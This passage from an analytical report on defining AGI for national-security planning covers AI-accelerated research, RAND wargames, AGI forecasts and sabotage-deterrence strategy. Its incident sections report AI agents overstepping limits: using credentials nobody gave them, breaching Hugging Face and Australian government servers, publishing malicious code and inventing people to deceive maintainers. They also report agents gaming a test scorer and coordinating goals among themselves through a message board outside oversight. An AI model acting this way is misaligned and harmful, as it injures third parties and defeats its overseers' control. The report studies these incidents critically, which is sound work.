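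The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

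In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document released with the model. These findings may be consistent with METR's. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. METR's ranges also include a doubling from AI alone, so the evidence is inconclusive. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

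METR lists several reasons to doubt its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

The redactions are a bigger problem for the public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR concedes in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it would like. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised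 a separate report from the company on the pace of its progress.

### Why twelvefold productivity can mean only twofold progress

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates than METR did. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's productivity.

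In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR found roughly this kind of speed-up in the autumn.

Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, though, it would be compatible with a doubling overall. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

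overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. The table gives the overall speed-up when the rest of the work takes as long as before.

| Share of working time that AI speeds up | That part runs 3 times faster | 12 times faster | 52 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
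| 50% | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 5.71 | 8.52 | 10.00 |

If optimising code and similar tasks took up 26% of a project, going from a threefold to a 52-fold speed-up on them would make the whole project only about a tenth faster. Staff who were 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest would double the overall pace. (The 26% row is only an illustration, since the share of work that Claude leads is not the same as a share of time, and Claude speeds up much of the remaining work too.)

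The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became Anthropic's constraint as Claude produced more code. METR found no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but that finding does not cover human review. METR also changed its mind several times about particular bottlenecks and is not confident of the conclusion.

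AI can also do a larger share of tasks without saving any time. Suppose an agent adds nine checks to every experiment a person runs, because the checks are easy to run. AI then does nine of every ten tasks, but the experiment finishes on the same day as before. If ideas get harder to find, as the growth models assume, faster research also does not bring proportionally faster progress.

A high share of automated work still matters. In the table's last column, automating 90% of the work limits the overall gain to a factor of ten, but automating 99% would raise that limit to 100. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its work with modest results, then speed up sharply as it automated the last few tasks.

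### Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition, and even people at the same company seem to use different ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defined it in September as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", and ETV Bharat reports that he considered it the main driver of recent advances. In its coverage of Anthropic's measurements from the same month, Business Today describes it as a point at which AI could independently contribute to increasingly capable successors, and reports that Anthropic has not reached it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it more strictly, as a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention.

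On the growth models' definition, which requires gains to compound, METR's findings are some evidence that the feedback has begun. Better models have apparently helped Anthropic make better models sooner, though one faster year does not show that the next will be faster still. METR reports that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, and that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs of them. An official who waited for AI that set its own research questions would therefore have missed the acceleration.

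Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump, when Mythos was released, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models. Anthropic invited METR in and gave it data for 11 weeks, but an analyst studying a foreign laboratory would usually have only the models that laboratory released. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, called automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise.

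## What AI agents did on real systems in 2026

In 2026, several tests and training runs of AI agents spilled onto real networks. Agents read non-public files on an Australian government website and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and at least three other organisations. Controlled tests leave open whether a system would take data that nobody had given it, which is the strongest form of data-seeking. The official accounts of these incidents are the best public evidence of it.

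### A missing file

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes a small incident on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a protein database file it needed for its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note on a shared internal service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day another agent, which had permission to use the internet, needed the same file. When public searches failed, it tried someone else's Hugging Face login token.

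Both agents were seeking data, but one asked for the file and the other used a credential nobody had given it. Neither needed a purpose of its own, since each had a task it could not finish without the file. Other agents found notes like these on the service and added their own, and it gradually became an unofficial message board.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it applies to public models to measure the agents' full ability. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked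 through the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, some agents that were stuck on their tasks set up a new message board. About 1,200 agents had used it by 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

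Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI began to discover its model's involvement on 19 July, after an alert about its own network. Agents had meanwhile gained administrator access to a research cluster there. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

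Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an earlier ExploitGym run. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents behind the breach had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. In its own account a month later, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver".

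METR came to a different view after examining about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. It concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most of them had already calculated the correct flag. But they had read that the scorer also checked whether an agent had used the specified weakness, and they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how it did this. They broke into a company to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, and their scores did not improve.

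METR's explanation is more convincing than OpenAI's because it accounts for agents that kept attacking for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's explanation may still be right about how the search began. But METR's evidence on motives is weaker than its counts of agents and messages. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They could not question the other model. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report marks.

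In this episode, the agents worked from a false premise and identified a gap in their information that no person had pointed out. Data-seeking can therefore be both resourceful and pointless, and a victim who tries to infer the attacker's purpose from what it took may look for a strategy where there was none.

### Goals that agents gave each other

The agents were trying to pass a test that people had set, but not all of them were pursuing an assigned task. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the group useful information. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own task altogether, and quotes one that wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

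The group was also good at recruiting. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain this inclination.

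This behavior went beyond splitting a task into sub-questions, but it did not amount to a freely chosen final goal, since the group was still trying to get passing scores on ExploitGym. An agent that ruined its own run to help the others had stopped doing what a person asked and taken up an aim from another machine. Zweibelson worries about an AGI that rewrites its own purpose, but the agents at OpenAI drifted from their assignments without having to invent a purpose.

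### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that early on 19 June the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, and that the government believes it did not reach personal information.

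This closely resembles the invented case of the analyst's system and the hospital records. The agent had an ordinary research question and had identified the evidence it lacked. When it could not get the data from one agency, it took what it could from another.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days later. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least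 five Australian government websites. OpenAI reported one of the other cases, involving the state of New South Wales, within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time monitoring.

The case also exposed a gap in the law. Trump's Executive Order 14409 has a similar gap, because it assumes that a person is behind an agent's theft. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current Australian law, and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted the recommendations of a rapid review, which include compulsory reporting of such incidents. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent them. Ministers did not have to decide whether the agent was AGI, because the reporting duty depends on an event and not on a capability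 threshold. But they still have to define when a model counts as out of control, which the official statement does not specify, according to Infobae.

### Anthropic's three breaches and the British tests

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of these runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

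The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
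- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This assessment is fair for how the attacks began, since the models had been misinformed about where they were. It is less persuasive for the four Opus runs, which continued after the misunderstanding had cleared up. Anthropic also sees a hint that newer models behave better, but says three incidents are too few to be confident.

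Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. A faulty prompt had made the challenge appear impossible within the rules to some agents, but others acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

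Both investigations report how many runs they counted, so a rate can be calculated for each. The rate is 8% for AISI and about one run in 23,500 for Anthropic. The gap is so large mainly because they counted different kinds of runs. AISI's runs all used a hard challenge with an open connection, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which access had been possible, and in most of those the model may have had no reason to look outside.

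In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. But these runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The same thing happened on a larger scale at OpenAI, where only a small share of the agents reached the message board, but almost all of those active when the attack began took part. Multiplying a rate per run by the number of runs would therefore badly underestimate the chance of hundreds of agents misbehaving together.

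### What the incidents imply for a definition of AGI

| Incident | Assigned task | Internet access | What nobody had authorised | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Pass a hacking test | Taken | Entering a company's servers and copying private code | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | Research medical spending | Presumably allowed | Reading non-public files | OpenAI, nearly two months later |
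| Anthropic's tests | Find a flag in a simulated network | Left open by mistake | Entering three organisations' systems | Anthropic, in a later review |
| AISI's tests | Solve a cybersecurity challenge | Granted | Deceiving people and trying to plant malicious code | AISI's security team |

The agents exceeded their authority in all four cases, but they gained internet access without permission only in the first. An official who looks only for systems that break out of confinement would miss the other three. Controls on access still matter, because an agent with no route to the internet could not have taken any of these actions.

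The incidents also confirm that unauthorised data-seeking is a poor test for AGI. It did not require exceptional skill: Anthropic's models used basic techniques, and Kwon was unimpressed by the Medicare hack. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face in the same month that it scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3. Whether a system takes data without permission depends largely on its restraint and the security around it.

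Attribution is the more urgent problem for a defence ministry. Hugging Face knew for days that an AI had attacked it, but not whose AI it was or whether anyone had ordered the attack.

### How far the evidence goes

All four incidents happened while a developer or an evaluator was training or testing models, generally with some safeguards off. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary use but much less relevant to a hostile state, which could run its own models without safeguards.

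The number of known incidents also depends heavily on how hard each company looks and how much it publishes. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, and Australia might never have found its own. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, many more than the public accounts describe in detail. In the autumn it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for others. A foreign laboratory may have reported no incidents because its agents caused none or because it never checked.

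## Exercises, forecasts and strategies that depend on the definition

The definition of AGI affects what evidence an intelligence officer collects to warn about a rival's AGI, when there is enough of it to raise the alarm, and how strong a response the officer suggests. If AGI means a system that can do most paid work, the officer might look for firms that have stopped hiring. If it means a system that improves itself, the officer needs to know how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI systems, which is far harder to learn from outside.

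The definition also affects which responses seem proportionate, because it often carries an assumption about AGI's consequences. A minister told that a rival has "AGI" might consider attacking a data centre if they take the term to mean a decisive weapon, but would probably want to buy a similar system if they take it to mean software that can do office work competently.

### How RAND's exercises work

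RAND has studied how officials might make such decisions in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who usually play the president's most senior security advisers. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, receive an update that usually makes it worse, and recommend a response. Participants don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

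Predd and colleagues ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. It begins with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then asks for government support, claiming to have passed a performance threshold that represents AGI. Participants had to judge whether either claim was credible and what reaching AGI first would be worth.

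Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Someone who thinks of AGI as a decisive weapon may take the company's announcement as the end of the race, while someone who thinks of it as a system with ordinary human abilities may expect years of testing and adoption to follow.

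Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review from April, describe this finding more strongly. They write that recommendations "varied dramatically" with participants' definitions and assumed lead times. The finding is plausible, but RAND's method relies on notes of what people said, so "dramatically" is a judgement about conversations in six sessions and not a measured effect. (Language models wrote most of the review's prose. The researchers checked it and report removing invented citations and overstated claims from the drafts.)

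In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, identifying the attacker mattered more than defining AGI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times, beginning in spring 2025. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the response would have to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had escaped human control, however, the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks, and it could hardly work closely with China while mobilising against it.

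Participants also identified measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening defences for military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. RAND found something similar in ten sessions of a third scenario, Viral Uplift, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. But the capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance, which would help detect a dangerous virus even if no AI had designed it.

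### What the exercises cannot establish

The exercises are good at finding missing plans, but they are not forecasts. RAND's designers decided that the agents in Robot Insurgency had escaped, so the participants' alarm is no evidence that real agents will escape. The designers also revealed the culprit after a week of game time, so the exercise shows how much officials would want to know who was responsible, but not whether they could find out. In the real attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers.

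The participants were not a representative sample of decision-makers either. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only 17 were current or former government officials. RAND selected many of the participants for their work on or interest in AI. It also made small changes to the scenario between sessions, and it acknowledges that it would need many more runs of a scenario to judge which policies are best.

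A more serious problem for this subject is that participants in Two Moonshots brought their own definitions of AGI, so people who already favoured confronting China may have chosen a definition that justified doing so. RAND could check for this by randomly assigning definitions to groups and keeping everything else the same. If the groups made different recommendations, the definition would be the likely cause.

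The exercises also begin once a crisis is obvious enough for the president's advisers to meet. A definition probably matters most before then, when an analyst has ambiguous evidence and must decide whether to alert anyone. An exercise that hid one important report among fifty routine ones would test that decision better.

Other exercises have had broadly similar results. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) concluded from 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* over four years that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to limiting catastrophic risks. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which followed a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, urges governments to prepare immediately for the most challenging scenarios. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the people who design these games tend to share assumptions about AI, and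 several games with the same assumption do not provide independent evidence for it.

### The events that forecasters have in mind

RAND can choose the date of its hypothetical crisis, but a defence planner needs a forecast. Published forecasts range from 2028 to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
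| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" meets a fixed list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" meets a harder list, which includes robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
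| Grace and colleagues, survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, the same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, need criteria that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues point out that these criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI. A system could pass a list of tests and still be unable to do most jobs. The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates therefore reflects different lists of criteria, not a disagreement about how quickly AI is improving.

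The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition. A system that outperformed nearly every lawyer, programmer and accountant but was a mediocre historian would not qualify. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.)

The median forecast of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists by then. If the forecasts are combined as though they came from one person, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it would not pass 50% until some years later. An official who reports that "experts expect AGI in 2050" leaves out both the condition and the definition.

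The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also predicts when an earlier milestone will arrive: the "automated coder", a system that could take over all the coding at a leading AI project. Coding is only part of AI research, so an automated coder might still need people to decide which experiments to run. The group's definition of AGI-level ability is far stricter and requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Treating the group's date for the automated coder as its date for AGI would make its AGI forecast seem earlier than it is.

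Readers have also mistaken one of the project's scenarios for its forecast. In *AI 2027*, which describes rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the scenario shows roughly their most likely outcome, while their median date for AGI was somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely date because AGI could arrive many years after that date but not many years before it. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

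The largest gap in the table, 69 years, comes from a single survey. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time economic deployment would take. However, respondents were instructed to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether employers would adopt it, and a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. The wording therefore probably explains most of the gap. The review also describes the survey's earlier milestone inconsistently, once as outperforming humans at every task and elsewhere as doing most professions as well as a typical person.

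### Disagreements about progress

A shared definition would not settle every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Experts also disagree on questions that hardly depend on a definition. In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

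Much of the disagreement is about whether larger versions of today's models will be enough or researchers need a new approach. Some is about whether AI that does AI research would speed up progress or run into the shortages of computing and ideas that the growth models describe. Both disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same definition.

Forecasters who seem to disagree about AGI's economic effects are often predicting different events. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because a new technology can take decades to have its full economic effect, as electricity did in factories. They could find out whether they disagree by predicting dates for the same set of precisely described events, such as the first AI to complete a month-long software project without help.

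Changes in forecasts over time are more informative than differences between definitions. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. On Metaculus, the date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These shifts are good evidence that forecasters now expect faster progress, but weaker evidence that the new dates are right, since forecasters read the same news and can all overreact or underreact to it. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert has substantially underestimated recent progress.

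### The case for threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy that does not depend on anyone declaring AGI. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper focuses on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, do expert-level virology and conduct AI research autonomously. AI skilled at hacking and virology could give terrorists abilities that few states have now. Autonomous research could lead to superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Only autonomous research overlaps with this report's criteria, namely self-improvement and probably setting questions.

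For terrorists, the strategy recommends tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into AI products. Its proposal for rival states is more controversial. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that builds superintelligence will either control it or lose control of it.
2. If the state keeps control, it may gain weapons that put its rivals at its mercy.
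3. If it loses control, the AI endangers everybody, including the rivals.
4. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case.
5. They can do so fairly easily, with anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a missile strike on a data centre.
6. A state that knows this should not try to gain sole control of superintelligence in the first place.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. One weapon they fear is a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals the location of submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A country whose submarines could no longer hide might fear that it could not retaliate against a nuclear attack.

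They also cite the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. That example shows that governments contemplate such attacks, but it doesn't show that threatening them works. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### Objections to MAIM

Mutual assured destruction deters the *use* of weapons that both sides already have, and a large nuclear attack is unmistakable. MAIM is supposed to deter *development*, so a rival has to act on a prediction before the project succeeds. Training a superintelligence might look much like training the next chatbot. Outsiders could easily miss Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 because some of the models involved were unreleased.

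Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce this danger by making data centres more transparent and by having states explain in advance how they would escalate. Both would help, but inspectors who count chips would learn how much computing power a project had, not what its models could do. A state also cannot explain how it would respond to a "destabilising" project without defining one, so the strategy still needs a definition, even though it avoids the term AGI.

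Step 2 is also open to question. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could not realistically test its plan beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, or disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would be a serious disadvantage for a nuclear power but not a threat to its survival. He worries more that AI will help small groups acquire weapons of mass destruction.

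Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer to Fearon's objection, because they also describe weapons that would give a state great power over others without overcoming their nuclear forces, for example by comprehensively destroying a country's infrastructure. The objection would not refute step 3 either, since an uncontrolled AI could be dangerous regardless of the nuclear balance. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that fear of a disarming first strike could cause a war even if such a strike were technically impossible.

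Mueller also warns that covert attacks may be hard to attribute, which weakens any threat to punish them. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, so a government might misjudge whether a bug or a foreign intelligence service caused a failure. Unattributed sabotage still delays a project, as a supporter of MAIM could point out, but a state that mistakenly believes it was sabotaged may retaliate.

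MAIM also conflicts with ordinary defence. Sabotage is a credible threat only while AI projects are vulnerable, and every government has reasons to protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Rivals would have less reason to attack a project if they expected it to survive.

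The better strategy depends on the kind of AGI one expects. Resilience is clearly preferable if a rival's AGI would bring a gradual advantage that others could match. If the rival is close to building a superintelligence that it cannot control, resilience would protect the project that everybody needs to stop. RAND has modelled the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the rivalry between the United States and China. These models don't settle which strategy is better, because someone still has to decide how large the advantage and the risks are, and that decision depends on how AGI is defined.

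MAIM explains fairly convincingly why a frightened government might attack a rival's project. It is much weaker as a way to keep the peace, at least until rivals agree on which activities would justify sabotage and how they would detect those activities.

### Would AGI end the uncertainty?

Kreps and colleagues did not ask their contributors to use a common definition of AGI, but most described a system that performs a general range of tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy. Two of the papers differ on whether a faster race would be more dangerous.

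Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states don't know what their rivals have or intend, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer because it would shorten this period. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments neglect safety and security when they hurry. He expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable work on a computer by 2027.

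Kreps's argument assumes that states would recognise AGI when it arrived. The reaction to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 suggests that they would not, since executives declared that AGI had arrived without naming a definition or a test. If governments can't agree that the threshold has been crossed, reaching it sooner won't end the ambiguity. Brundage's concern doesn't depend on a threshold, because hurried companies can make dangerous mistakes with any powerful system. Kreps's point about transparency is still sound, and governments could pursue transparency without trying to reach AGI sooner.

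Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe avoid defining AGI by focusing on the difference between military and civilian AI. Their paper in the same collection proposes a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable, for example with special hardware or verifiable watermarks. The idea is practical for AI that steers a missile, but would be less useful for a general model that both students and armies use.

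### Capabilities as warning signs

On 18 September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss how to recognise dangerous AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), speakers suggested three ways to define AGI by what it could do:

- It could supply general mental labour on a huge scale, like "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power.
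- It could act as a "deception machine" that leaves governments and armed forces unsure what is true.
- It could "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research.

These three definitions are more useful to an intelligence agency than a comparison with human intelligence, though some are more useful than others. An agency can estimate how many copies of a programming model a rival could run. It would struggle to measure how confused a government was or to tell whether a machine had caused the confusion. Only the definition about automation resembles the self-improvement criterion, and none of the three mentions seeking data.

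The federation favours "no-regrets" measures, which would be worthwhile whatever happened. It also recommends "signposts" such as the ability to automate research and development, work autonomously for long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military decisions. The signposts need numerical thresholds, because AI already automates some research, and a staff officer who uses a chatbot to summarise a report could claim that it contributes to military decisions.

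Sarma and colleagues do offer a numerical threshold, suggesting that officials should revise any plan that assumes slow progress if AI has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. But the threshold is of little use without a clear definition of "substantially automated", which determines whether Anthropic has already passed it. If the term means that AI does at least large parts of the task, Anthropic was well past the threshold in August 2026, when this was true of more than 90% of its AI research and development. The company was only about halfway there if AI must lead the work, since AI led 26% of it.

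Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a strategic response. AI has passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone caused a dramatic change in policy. They are right that a government shouldn't launch an attack because a measure narrowly crossed a threshold. But automatic triggers are reasonable for small steps, such as calling a meeting or repeating a test, and they make it harder for officials to explain away each new result.

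*Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes AGI as an arbitrary term that may matter to industry insiders but is irrelevant to the main questions of national policy. It praises the White House's AI Action Plan for leaving the term out, and calls for more attention to how people deploy and adopt AI.

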